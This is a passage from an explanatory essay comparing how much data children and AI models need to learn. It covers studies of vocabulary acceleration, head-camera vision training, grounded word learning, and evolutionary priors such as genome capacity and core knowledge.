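Psychologists often describe word learning as accumulation. Each word is a bucket, each time the child hears it a drop falls in, and the child knows the word once the bucket is full. Frank's model adds the possibility that the drops grow. It gives the probability that child *i* says word *j* at age *t*, in months:

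$$P_{ij}(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i(t)-\delta_j)}},\qquad \theta_i(t)=\xi_i+\kappa_i\log\frac{t}{18}+\text{constant}$$

Here θ is the child's ability and δ is the word's difficulty. A child with a higher ξ learns more efficiently at every age. The exponent κ measures acceleration. When κ = 1, each month of speech adds the same amount, and when κ is above 1, later months add more than earlier ones.

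Across the five groups of children, the average κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. If a child has a 9% chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months is 73% with a κ of 11.5, the figure for one of the English groups, but only 12% with a κ of 1. Without acceleration, the model fitted badly. It predicted that half of children would say some words only by 254 months, or 21 years. With acceleration, the latest such age was 35 months.

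Acceleration means that children need fewer exposures to learn each new word. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo may repeat it the next day. Frank estimates exposures from a word's frequency and an input of about 561,000 words a month. At that rate, a child would have heard a word that occurs once in every 10,000 words about 1,000 times by 18 months, and a word that occurs once in every million 17 times by 30 months. Words learned late also tend to be rare, so exposures would decline somewhat even without acceleration, but for nouns the decline was about seven times as steep in the accelerating model as in the model without acceleration.

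Frank then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words of conversation with children, about as much language as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how the models' predictions of several hundred words improved with more data and fitted a curve for each word, whose steepness corresponds to κ. The typical κ was about 1. It was still about 1 when he trained 180 models from scratch on between half a million and 24 million words, so repeated passes through the same text do not explain the result. The same method still gave values of roughly 8 to 10 for two of the English groups of children. Each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the models' error that further data could remove, however much they had already seen, as a scaling law predicts, whereas children's returns rose as they learned.

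This is the clearest evidence so far of a difference in how learning proceeds, but the size of the exponent should be treated with caution. Parents report what a child says, and a child may understand a word for months before pronouncing it. If speech becomes easier in the second year, many words will appear on the checklist at about the same time, and part of the acceleration will come from easier pronunciation rather than better learning. Language models don't have to learn to pronounce words. Frank chose spoken words because parents report them more reliably than words a child only understands, and he names direct vocabulary tests as the next step.

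The two exponents also measure growth against different things: the amount of text for models and age for children. Frank found that the amount of speech around children barely changes between 8 and 36 months, so age is a reasonable stand-in for words heard. But everything else that changes with age also affects the exponent. Frank's evidence comes from how well the equations fit, and nobody has changed a child's or a model's learning conditions to test what causes the acceleration. His comparison covers only one model design with ordinary pretraining and only the first three years of life.

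### Why children need fewer words

In 2023, Frank proposed three possible reasons for the gap: concepts children have before they learn language, the link between words and what children see and touch, and social interaction. His work on acceleration adds two more, maturation and learning to learn. The evidence for them is uneven.

Prior concepts might include an early understanding of objects, other people and events, or a brain structure that lets children acquire that understanding quickly. The BabyLM results show that a learner's starting design can make a tenfold difference in how much data it needs, and the question test shows that ordinary networks tend to learn the wrong kind of rule. Both fit the idea that children start with a better prior. But the winning designs changed how a network passes on information and what it has to predict. They contain no concept of an object or a person,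 so these results don't test whether such concepts would reduce the number of words a learner needs.

Grounding, the link between words and the senses, is a poor explanation for the grammar that BLiMP tests, because a text-only model trained on 100 million words scores within a few points of an adult. It could explain more about meaning and everyday knowledge, where models trained on speech from children's homes scored no better than chance. But the models trained on GPT-4's conversations improved at everyday knowledge without any visual input, so at least some of it can be learned from text. Those conversations are a much richer source than a family's talk, because they draw on all of GPT-4's training data.

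Mayer Martins and colleagues tested one form of social interaction. They gave a small GPT-2 model the opening of a fairy tale, had it write the rest, and used a larger model, Llama 3.1, to score the result for readability, coherence and creativity. They then used reinforcement learning to train the small model to get higher scores. After 331,200 stories, a model trained on 90 million words before the feedback scored higher than one trained on 500 million words without it. They conclude that a million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of training text.

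This comparison makes the feedback look more efficient than it was, because the 410 million words were repeated passes through the same 90 million, and the million words exclude the small model's own stories, which came to as many as 33 million tokens. The model that scored the stories also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from matching that model's preferences. Scores on most of the BabyLM tests, including grammar, hardly changed, though accuracy at keeping track of things in a story rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. This kind of feedback seems to help a model use the language it has already learned, but the study gives no evidence that it helps a model learn grammar from fewer words. A score out of three is also much more limited than the feedback of a parent, who answers, points and waits for a reply.

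The acceleration could come from maturation. Memory and the speed at which children recognise words improve greatly in the first three years, and a child who recognises familiar words sooner has more time to work out the unfamiliar one. It could also come from learning to learn, as children use the words and grammar they know to narrow down what a new word can mean. Frank thinks a change in what children hear is a less likely cause, because parents do not usually tune their speech closely to a child's level, and putting text in order of difficulty does not help models.

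Maturation and learning to learn both increase with age, so his data cannot separate them. Mitchell and McMurray (2009) simulated a simple version of learning to learn, in which each known word made later words easier. This changed the timing of vocabulary growth but could not make it accelerate unless the words' difficulties already did so. For learning to learn to explain the acceleration, children would have to acquire something more general, such as a rule about which features of an object its name depends on.

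The difference matters for machines because a model might learn to learn through training, whereas ordinary pretraining has no equivalent of a maturing brain. Large language models do pick up new words from a prompt, but Frank notes that this ability usually appears only after training on far more words than a child hears. He points to an alternative studied by Wang and colleagues (2025), in which a model trains on many small word-learning problems so that it practises learning from a few examples instead of only predicting text.

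## Object recognition learned from a child's amount of seeing

BabyLM limits a model to a child's amount of text. Doing the same for vision requires a record of what children see, which psychologists have made by fitting children with head-mounted cameras. SAYCam, a widely used collection, has about 500 hours of video from three children, who wore a camera for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. BabyView is newer, has a higher resolution and is still growing. Its 2025 release had 868 hours from 34 children, and its 2026 release has 2,701 hours from 51.

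Even the larger release is shorter than the roughly 4,000 hours that one child spends awake in a year. Successes in these tests are therefore more informative than failures, since a model that falls short may only need more hours of video than it was given, which is fewer than a toddler spends looking at the world. However, recordings pooled from 51 homes are more varied than one child's life.

The recordings have no labels, so researchers use self-supervised learning, in which the right answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) introduced a method for video, called temporal classification, in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*. They cut one child's recordings into episodes of just under five minutes and trained a network to identify which episode a frame came from. The exact pattern of light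 changes from one frame to the next while the room and the toys stay the same, so a network does well by learning to recognize the room and the toys. To test what the network had learned, they froze it and used labelled pictures to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its output. On objects from the child's own surroundings, the network sometimes did better than one trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs.

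How much a network learns from the same recordings depends heavily on the training method. Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025), in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, trained several networks on 194 hours of recordings from one child in SAYCam and tested them on 12 kinds of toy. A network trained with DINO, which learns to describe differently altered copies of a picture in the same way, recognised 81% of the toys. A network of similar design that learned by filling in hidden parts of video clips recognised 33%.

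### Four years or a billion

The toy test is easy by human standards. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, used a harder test and estimated how many years of visual experience a network would need to recognise objects as well as a person. The estimates range from four years to more than a billion, depending on the method and the test.

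Orhan combined SAYCam with films and with head-camera video from adults, 1,301 hours in all, and trained networks on the whole set and on random stretches of a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of it. He then tested them on ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses (top-5 accuracy). He set human level at 90% correct, based on an earlier experiment in which two trained people, who could consult 13 labelled examples of each category, made errors on 5.1% and 12.0% of the pictures. His networks also got 13 labelled examples per category, a total of 13,000 photographs, or about 1% of ImageNet's training set.

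Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in video, so Orhan drew a straight line through the scores and extended it to 90%. If the line passes through an accuracy of *a* at 1,301 hours and rises by *b* points per tenfold increase, then

$$\text{hours needed}=1{,}301\times 10^{(90-a)/b}$$

For temporal classification, Orhan's published scores give an *a* of 42.7 and a *b* of 7.0. The network therefore needs almost seven more tenfold increases, which comes to 7.5 billion hours, or close to 900,000 years of watching day and night. This estimate is very sensitive to *b*, which is in the exponent. If *b* were 8 instead of 7, the estimate would be about 120,000 years.

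The table gives his estimates for temporal classification and DINO, next to the accuracy the networks actually reached with all 1,301 hours.

| Labelled photographs | Temporal classification, measured | Years to reach 90% | DINO, measured | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.9 million | 43.7% | 1.4 billion |
| 2% of ImageNet | 54.6% | 6,400 | 55.7% | 2.3 million |
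| All of ImageNet, linear probe | 66.7% | 3.9 | 67.2% | about 1,000 |

The two methods' measured accuracies differ by about a point in each row, but their estimates differ by a factor of hundreds or more. With 1% of the labels, DINO was ahead at every amount of video Orhan tried, yet its estimate is some 1,500 times as long. It did much better than temporal classification after only 1.3 hours of video, so its line starts higher and rises more slowly. The calculation therefore gives a method a longer estimate for learning a lot from very little data. The statistical uncertainty is also large, with a 95% confidence interval of 30 million to 300 billion years for DINO with 1% of the labels.

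The number of labels matters just as much. Another 13,000 labelled photographs raised accuracy by 12 points and cut the estimate by a factor of about 140 for temporal classification and 600 for DINO. It is unclear which row is the fair comparison with humans, because the two people tested had already seen many of the categories and heard their names long before the test. Orhan included the 2% condition to allow for this, but nobody knows how many named examples of a bicycle an adult has seen. The linear probe gives the only estimate that fits within a childhood, but it uses over a million labelled photographs, far more than any person gets.

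The human standard is also weak, because it rests on two people, one of whom scored 88%, below the 90% mark. Both were trained for the task, and ImageNet includes fine distinctions, such as dog breeds, that most children could not make. The estimates therefore compare a child's kind of experience with a trained adult's performance.

Even so, networks like Orhan's would not have reached the human score within a lifetime by training on more video. The lowest estimate with a human-like number of labels is 6,400 years, and its confidence interval begins at 900 years. This conclusion is limited to those networks, which were small and processed images at low resolution.

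### Larger networks and sharper pictures

Two years later, the same researcher reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023). He increased the amount of video almost fourfold, to 4,971 hours, and varied the network's size and the pictures' resolution. The largest network had 633 million parameters, 29 times as many as the smallest, and the sharpest pictures measured 476 by 476 pixels instead of 224 by 224. He switched to a method called a masked autoencoder, which hides 80% of a picture and trains the network to fill it in. This method is cheap to run, so he could train 78 networks on a modest academic budget.

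He then fitted a formula in which the three factors multiply:

$$\text{accuracy}=f(n)\times g(d)\times h(r),\qquad f(n)=p+q\log n$$

Here *n* is the amount of video, *d* the number of parameters and *r* the number of pixels. *g* and *h* have the same form as *f* but their own constants, and all six constants come from the fit. Because the terms multiply, a larger network with sharper pictures gains more accuracy from each extra hour of video. The slope of the line was fixed in the 2021 calculation.

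| | Video | Parameters | Pixels | Accuracy with 1% of labels | Accuracy with 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network trained | 5,000 hours | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Everything doubled (projected) | 10,000 hours | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Everything quadrupled (projected) | 20,000 hours | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

Twenty thousand hours is how long a five-year-old has been awake, based on LeCun's figure of 16,000 waking hours by age four. But the projected network passes 90% only with 2% of the labels. It falls short with 1%, the share allowed in the human experiment.

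The new result is consistent with the old one. When Orhan looked only at his smallest network at the lowest resolution and again extrapolated from the amount of video, he got 1 million to 100 million years, much the same as in 2021. The estimates were so large because more video had to make up for a network that was too small and images whose resolution was too low. He points out that the human brain may have some 100 trillion connections devoted to vision, so a network with a few billion parameters is still small by comparison.

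The higher resolution also makes it harder to say what counts as the same amount of data. A 952 by 952 pixel image has 18 times as many pixels as a 224 by 224 one, so the projected network takes in far more data per hour. This seems fair in a comparison with people, whose eyes have a higher resolution than either, but it means that part of the saving in hours comes from using more data per hour.

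The 2023 figures are also extrapolated, but over a much shorter range. The 2021 projection extended seven to ten orders of magnitude beyond the data, while the newer one quadruples each factor. Its formula has no ceiling and would eventually predict accuracies above 100%, so it must fail somewhere, possibly as accuracy approaches the human level. Orhan tried two other formulas and got broadly similar results. The video is also less childlike than the paper's title suggests. About three quarters of it comes from Ego4D, a collection that 923 people recorded during daily activities, and only a tenth comes from SAYCam. However, Orhan had earlier found that networks trained on equal amounts of Ego4D and SAYCam did about equally well.

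Recognising distorted pictures takes more data. People correctly identify 72.3% of a set of ImageNet pictures that researchers have blurred, turned into sketches or silhouettes, or altered in other ways. Orhan's best network got 39.0%, even with the additional labels. He projects 70.6%, slightly under the human score, if video, parameters and pixels all increase 25-fold. That would take about 124,000 hours of video, or 21 years at 16 waking hours a day. If the projection is right, a network would need roughly an adult's visual experience to recognise distorted pictures nearly as well as an adult, which is no evidence of a large gap in data efficiency. However, the projection goes far beyond anything he measured.

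### Learning what words refer to

ImageNet tests rely on labelled photographs, but children mostly learn the names of things from people talking around them. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much a model can learn from that kind of evidence. They took 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child, about 1% of the time the child was awake between 6 and 25 months, and paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network in the model turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Contrastive learning then made the two lists more alike when the frame and utterance occurred together and less alike when they did not. The model had no built-in assumptions about what words can mean.

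In the test, the model was given a word and had to choose the matching picture from four. On frames from the child's own recordings, covering 22 things such as cars, cribs and sand, it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model of the same general type trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%, so the model had learned from the pairing of what the child heard with what the child saw.

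The model did much worse on photographs of new objects against a white background, scoring 34.7% to CLIP's 99.4%. A toddler who knows the word "ball" can apply it to balls at someone else's house, but this model could do so only for some words. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they are getting in order to generalise. The results support the narrower claim that a network can begin to connect words with things after 1% of one child's experience. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the training separately for each of the three SAYCam children and found learnable links between words and objects in every case.

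A tougher test gave a more discouraging result. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (May 2026) published a benchmark that draws its vocabulary from a model's own training text, including rare words, and tests eight kinds of grammatical construction. They trained two types of model, one contrastive and one that learned to write captions, on roughly equal amounts of material from four sources: BabyView, Ego4D, instructional web videos, and captioned photographs. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the words in each source match the pictures.

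| Training material | Match between words and pictures | Contrastive model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the models learned almost nothing from BabyView that this test could detect. The contrastive model scored only 53.4% on nouns and adjectives alone, so grammar was not the main problem. The most likely reason the results differ from the 2024 study's is the choice of words, since the earlier test used common objects from the child's own surroundings.

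Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the loose connection between what people say to a child and what the child is looking at. A parent may talk about lunch while the child looks at the cat. To test this explanation, the researchers gave a growing share of the photographs the wrong captions. The contrastive model's score fell from 66.5% to 64.6% with half of the captions wrong, 61.2% with three quarters wrong and 48.8% with all of them wrong. Matching captions to photographs therefore matters, but even with only a quarter of the captions correct, the model did much better than the one trained on BabyView, so something else about the children's recordings must make them hard to learn from.

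An October 2026 preprint, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, suggests that the pictures themselves matter. To separate learning to see from learning words, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) froze networks that had already learned to see and trained only the link between their output and the words in 2,441 hours of English-language recordings from 48 BabyView children. Some of the networks had learned from 1.7 billion internet pictures and others only from BabyView frames. The test was again to choose one picture out of four, for 60 common objects.

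The model was right 81.6% of the time with the best internet-trained network. Models with BabyView-trained vision scored above chance but much lower at every amount of data. The internet-trained networks also did better when the test used frames from children's cameras, so a match with the style of the test pictures does not explain the gap. All the networks could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, but the BabyView-trained ones did worse when they had to learn names from cluttered scenes in real homes.

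So the words in a few thousand hours of home life are enough for a model to learn many common nouns, provided its vision is already good. The remaining data problem is in vision. Sampled at one frame a second, the BabyView release contains about 10 million images. The internet-trained networks had roughly 170 times as many, and those images were far more varied. The experiment can't separate the effect of number from the effect of variety. Children may also get part of this ability from evolution, in which case a network trained from scratch has more to learn.

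Frank and colleagues also had an AI model judge which utterances referred to something visible. It picked out 10% of them, though a check against human judgements suggests the true share is about 16%. Training on only the selected 10% raised the best score from 81.6% to 88.8%. A learner who can tell which remarks are about something in view therefore needs to hear far fewer remarks. Toddlers are good at following what a speaker is attending to, and those who are better at it tend to learn words faster, but these models treat every utterance alike.

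The models also learn at a different pace from children. One-year-olds know few of the 40 words that Frank and colleagues could compare, though they have been awake for longer than the training set lasts. Children learn the words much faster during their second year, while the models improve steadily from the start. Frank found the same difference between children and text-only models, so adding pictures is not enough to make models speed up as children do. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored 48%, partly because many of the words never occurred in its training data.

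### Predicting how a scene will move

For abilities that don't involve names, models come much closer to learning from a child's amount of data. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), an April preprint from Stanford, describes a network that learns to predict how a scene changes over a fraction of a second. It then performs tasks "zero-shot", meaning without any examples of them.

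Each training step uses two frames from a video, between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. The network receives the whole first frame but only 10% of the second, as small square patches chosen at random, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. The patches are too few to show what the objects look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the first frame and use the patches to work out how the objects and the camera have moved. This trains it to keep what things look like separate from how they move, without any information about what an object is.

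After training, researchers query the network by changing its input slightly and comparing the new prediction with the old one. To find the outline of a cup, they take one patch on the cup and place it a little to the side in the second frame, as if the cup had moved. The network predicts that the rest of the cup moves too and the table stays still, so the pixels that move belong to the cup. Researchers can also track a point from one frame to the next to get its motion. The same tracking between the views from two side-by-side cameras gives depth, because near points shift more than distant ones.

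Aw and colleagues trained the network on the 868 hours of the 2025 BabyView release, about three months of waking life. They compared it mainly with specialised systems that had learned each task from labelled data:

- At tracking points in real videos, it was competitive with the best specialised systems. In computer-generated scenes it did slightly worse than they did.
- At judging which of two points is further away, it was right more than 90% of the time. It outperformed general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and came second only to a specialised system that also uses two views.
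- At outlining objects, it matched several systems trained on a large labelled collection but did slightly worse than SAM 2, a leading specialised model from Meta.
- At predicting what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects, it was close to 100% correct in almost every category.

They then trained it on 132 hours of recordings from a single child, about two weeks of waking life at ten hours a day, and it did about as well on most tasks. It also did about as well when it went through the recordings only once, in roughly the order the child had lived them. Most networks see their training data many times in random order, which no child can do, so this single pass matches a child's experience more closely than the training in the other studies.

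The design of the training task made a large difference. When Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames, instead of showing one whole and hiding most of the other, performance dropped substantially. The standard version of V-JEPA 2, the video model from LeCun's research programme, was almost perfect on the hand-and-object test, but a version trained on BabyView was not. The same few hundred hours of video can therefore be enough for one training method and far too little for another, which counts against premise 1 of the data-hunger argument for these abilities. It also suggests that a better training task can greatly reduce the amount of data a skill requires.

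However, some of this success comes from the queries, which people wrote to turn the network's predictions into outlines and depths. When Aw and colleagues read out the same network by the usual method of comparing features, it did only about as well as other self-supervised models, and it was worse than DINOv3, the latest version of DINO, at outlining objects. They suggest that evolution may have given children similar instructions in the form of fixed brain circuits. If it did not, children have to learn something that people built into this model.

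The tests also leave out the abilities that the other models struggled with. Aw and colleagues did not test whether the network can name or categorize objects, so its results cannot be compared with Orhan's ImageNet estimates or the word-learning studies. They also did not test object permanence, the knowledge that a toy still exists after it rolls under the sofa. That requires memory, and this network receives only two frames at a time, less than half a second apart. When the future is uncertain, it predicts a blurred average of the possibilities.

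No children took the tests either. Aw and colleagues assumed that people would do almost perfectly on such everyday tasks and used the specialised systems as a stand-in for human performance. The network acquired depth perception early in training and outlining much later, but they warn that this order partly reflects how hard each test is. Researchers would have to give infants and the network the same tests at matching stages to find out which needs less visual experience to learn these skills.

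## What people bring from evolution and earlier experience

Most of the networks in these matched-data tests began with random parameters, whereas a child begins with a brain shaped by evolution. Critics of the data-hunger argument therefore often call the comparison unfair. They say that evolution served as pretraining for humans, so anyone who counts a model's trillions of tokens should also count the experience of a person's ancestors. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what people inherit and how much of their advantage they learn after birth.

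A small example shows how a prior saves data. A machine prints numbers from 1 to 16. A hidden rule allows only four of them, and the machine picks among those four at random. It prints 2, 8 and 16. Two learners try to find the rule using Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{rule}\mid\text{data})=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{rule})\,P(\text{rule})}{\sum_{r}P(\text{data}\mid r)\,P(r)}$$

The broad learner considers every possible set of four numbers, while the narrow learner considers only runs of four consecutive numbers and sequences in which each number is double the last. Each learner first treats all the rules it considers as equally likely. A rule that allows all three numbers gives the data a probability of (1/4)³, and any other rule gives it zero, so the rules that fit remain equally likely.

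| Numbers seen | Rules left, narrow learner | Rules left, broad learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1,820 |
| 2 | 4 | 455 |
| 2, 8 | 2 | 91 |
| 2, 8, 16 | 1 | 13 |

After three numbers, the narrow learner is certain that the rule is 2, 4, 8, 16. The broad learner gives that rule a 1 in 13 chance and can't improve on this until the machine prints the fourth number. But if the rule had been 2, 8, 11, 16, the narrow learner would have been just as certain, but wrong.

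Every learner needs some restriction of this kind. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out that a learner who allows complicated enough formulas can continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with any number.

### What fits in a genome

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) describes two nested processes: evolution changes the genome over generations, and learning changes the brain within a lifetime. Training a network has to do the work of both, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". If we count evolution's data, people have had far more than any model, because evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

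However, very little of that data can reach a child, because it has to pass through the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record:

$$3\times10^{9}\ \text{base pairs}\times 2\ \text{bits}=6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}\approx 750\ \text{megabytes}$$

The human genome can hold about 750 megabytes, at two bits per base, and only part of it concerns the brain. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which counts a byte for each base, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Patel estimates that the most advanced models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill 10 terabytes, more than 13,000 times the genome's capacity.

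Zador makes the same comparison with the brain. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and specifying the target of one connection takes 37 bits. Listing every connection would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to specify every one.

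So people cannot inherit knowledge weight by weight, as a copy of a trained model does, but they could still inherit a strong prior. In the number example, one sentence was enough to cut 1,820 possible rules to 15. A genome could likewise specify the brain's architecture, the rules by which connections change, the signals that count as rewards, and a developmental programme that determines which abilities mature first. Similarly, convolutional networks in machine learning apply the same feature detectors everywhere in a picture. This design takes little space to specify, but it means the network doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each corner.

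Zador suggests that the genome's small size may help, because only general rules fit into it, and general rules are more likely to work in new situations. He notes that the brain's visual and auditory areas have similar wiring. He also mentions a lungfish with a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, which suggests that the human genome could have been larger. His conjecture is reasonable, but genome size alone is weak evidence for it.

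Patel credits evolution with finding better settings and goals for learning, but thinks the equivalent of fitting the parameters still happens within each lifetime. If he is right, the reply from evolution leaves much of the sceptics' case intact. A child would still be learning a language from a few hundred million words at most, using a learning method that machines lack, as in the diagnostic version of the argument. But whatever machines lack would have to fit into 750 megabytes, so it would be small, though not necessarily easy to find.

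### Innate rewards and learning rules

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, suspects that the missing part is mostly rewards and training goals. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 interview with Patel, he says that AI developers prefer simple goals, such as predicting the next token, whereas evolution may have given different brain areas many specific goals that switch on at different stages of development.

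One difficulty for this idea is that a genome cannot specify most of the things people come to care about. For example, people feel embarrassed at the thought of a famous scientist hearing them make a mistake on a podcast, but the genome contains no description of either. Marblestone draws on a theory by Steven Byrnes that divides the brain into two systems. The "steering subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate responses and its own crude visual system, which can detect faces and threats. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, builds a detailed model of the world from experience.

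In Marblestone's example, the steering subsystem makes a person flinch when something small and dark, such as a spider, moves quickly towards them. Part of the amygdala learns to predict that flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just before. Because the cortex also represents words and ideas, this part of the amygdala can later respond when someone says "there's a spider on your back". The genome has to supply only the flinch and a mechanism that learns to predict it.

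Innate rewards could save data by directing a child's attention. In the BabyView experiments on word learning, models learned more from the 10% of utterances that seemed to refer to something visible than from all of them. A child born with an interest in faces and in what other people look at might select similar utterances without help. Nobody has measured how much data this saves. Marblestone calls his own view a hunch and Byrnes's theory very speculative.

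Others suggest that the brain may have a better learning algorithm. Marblestone raises the possibility that the cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a standard language model only predicts what comes next. Byrnes seems to credit the algorithm more than the rewards. He argues that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one could, he says, developers would already have used it, because that would be much easier than what the self-driving companies do. The machine in his thought experiment also has earlier experience, so pointing to a teenager's childhood doesn't answer his argument. But nobody has run the experiment with a very large network, and developers might have avoided one because it wouldn't fit into a car's computer.

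### What infants know

The clearest evidence of inherited knowledge comes from animals. Zador cites closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them when they first see them.

Researchers can't raise human infants under such conditions, so they look for abilities that appear early. Developmental psychologists call an early grasp of objects, agents and a few other basic categories "core knowledge". Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) summarise some of the findings in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. Infants as young as two months expect objects to move as connected wholes, and they begin to sort things by similarity at three to five months. Children can't tell a cliff from a step they can walk down until about 18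 months, and they usually don't recognise individual objects rapidly until 18 to 24 months.

An ability that appears at two months may have been learned, since the infant has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things. The Stanford network that predicts how scenes move learned to judge depth and outline objects from 132 hours of one child's recordings, though people designed its training task and queries.

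### Games without familiar cues

Dubey and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps adults play a new game by hiding the cues that knowledge depends on. They built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked but kept its layout and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version. Players were told only the controls and to finish quickly.

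| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background textures that hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
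| All of the object cues hidden together | about 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could solve it only by memorising it. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay, which suggests that the average understates the difficulty. Even this version left some priors intact, because things still fell downwards and the arrow keys worked as usual. Changing either of those in the original game raised the time to about three minutes.

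Some of these priors are learned, since nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. Replacing the key, the door and the other objects with plain blocks made people take 2.4 times as long. Other priors, such as the expectation that a distinct object is worth investigating, could be inherited or learned very early. Dubey and colleagues conclude that the priors infants acquire earliest matter most in the game. Their figures give only weak support for this, because the versions of the game that hid the early priors also hid others. Adding decoys to the plain blocks multiplied the time by a further 1.8, less than the 2.4 for the plain blocks alone. The players were also adults, with both their inheritance and decades of experience, so the experiment cannot show how much of their advantage came from each.

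A comparison with a reinforcement-learning agent suggests that the hidden cues explain only part of the gap. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When new textures hid the objects' meaning, people needed 6,500 actions, while the agent needed roughly as many as before. If hiding all the object cues slowed people 11-fold in this game, as it did in the larger one, they would still need less than a hundredth of the agent's actions. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two different games. The remaining difference could come from priors that the researchers left in place or from people having a better way of learning.

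Human priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### A program with human-like assumptions

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues gave a program called EMPA assumptions like those people bring to a game. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Both were shown only coloured blocks, so neither could rely on recognising a key or a monster.

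EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some of them move or chase others, that events happen when objects touch, and that the player wins or loses when the count of some kind of object reaches zero. It uses Bayes' theorem to find the rules that best explain its observations. It then plans to bring together objects it has not yet observed touching, and once it has inferred how to win, it breaks the route to the goal into smaller steps. With ten kinds of object, there are over 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, but about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could identify any one of them.

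The researchers' measure of learning efficiency rewards both how far a player gets and how quickly. For a player who wins *w* of a game's *L* levels in *s* steps, it is

$$\kappa=\frac{w}{L}\times\frac{w}{s}$$

On 79 of the 90 games, EMPA was between a tenth as efficient as people and ten times as efficient. DDQN, an improved version of the DQN system that did poorly at Frostbite, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player has to push boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and never solved the rest. EMPA needed planned exploration as well as knowledge of objects. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with largely random exploration, it failed about as often as DDQN.

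EMPA is not deep learning, so its success doesn't show that a neural network could learn as quickly. It received a list of objects and their positions and did not have to find them in a picture. Its theories were also written in the language that defines the games, so the correct theory was always among those it could consider. Its built-in assumptions therefore fit the games even better than people's do. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the assumptions fit less well, and they leave open whether machines could acquire such assumptions from experience alone. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) adds that EMPA was slow and could express only rules about two objects colliding. A successor described in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) removes that restriction by having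 a language model write the theories in Python.

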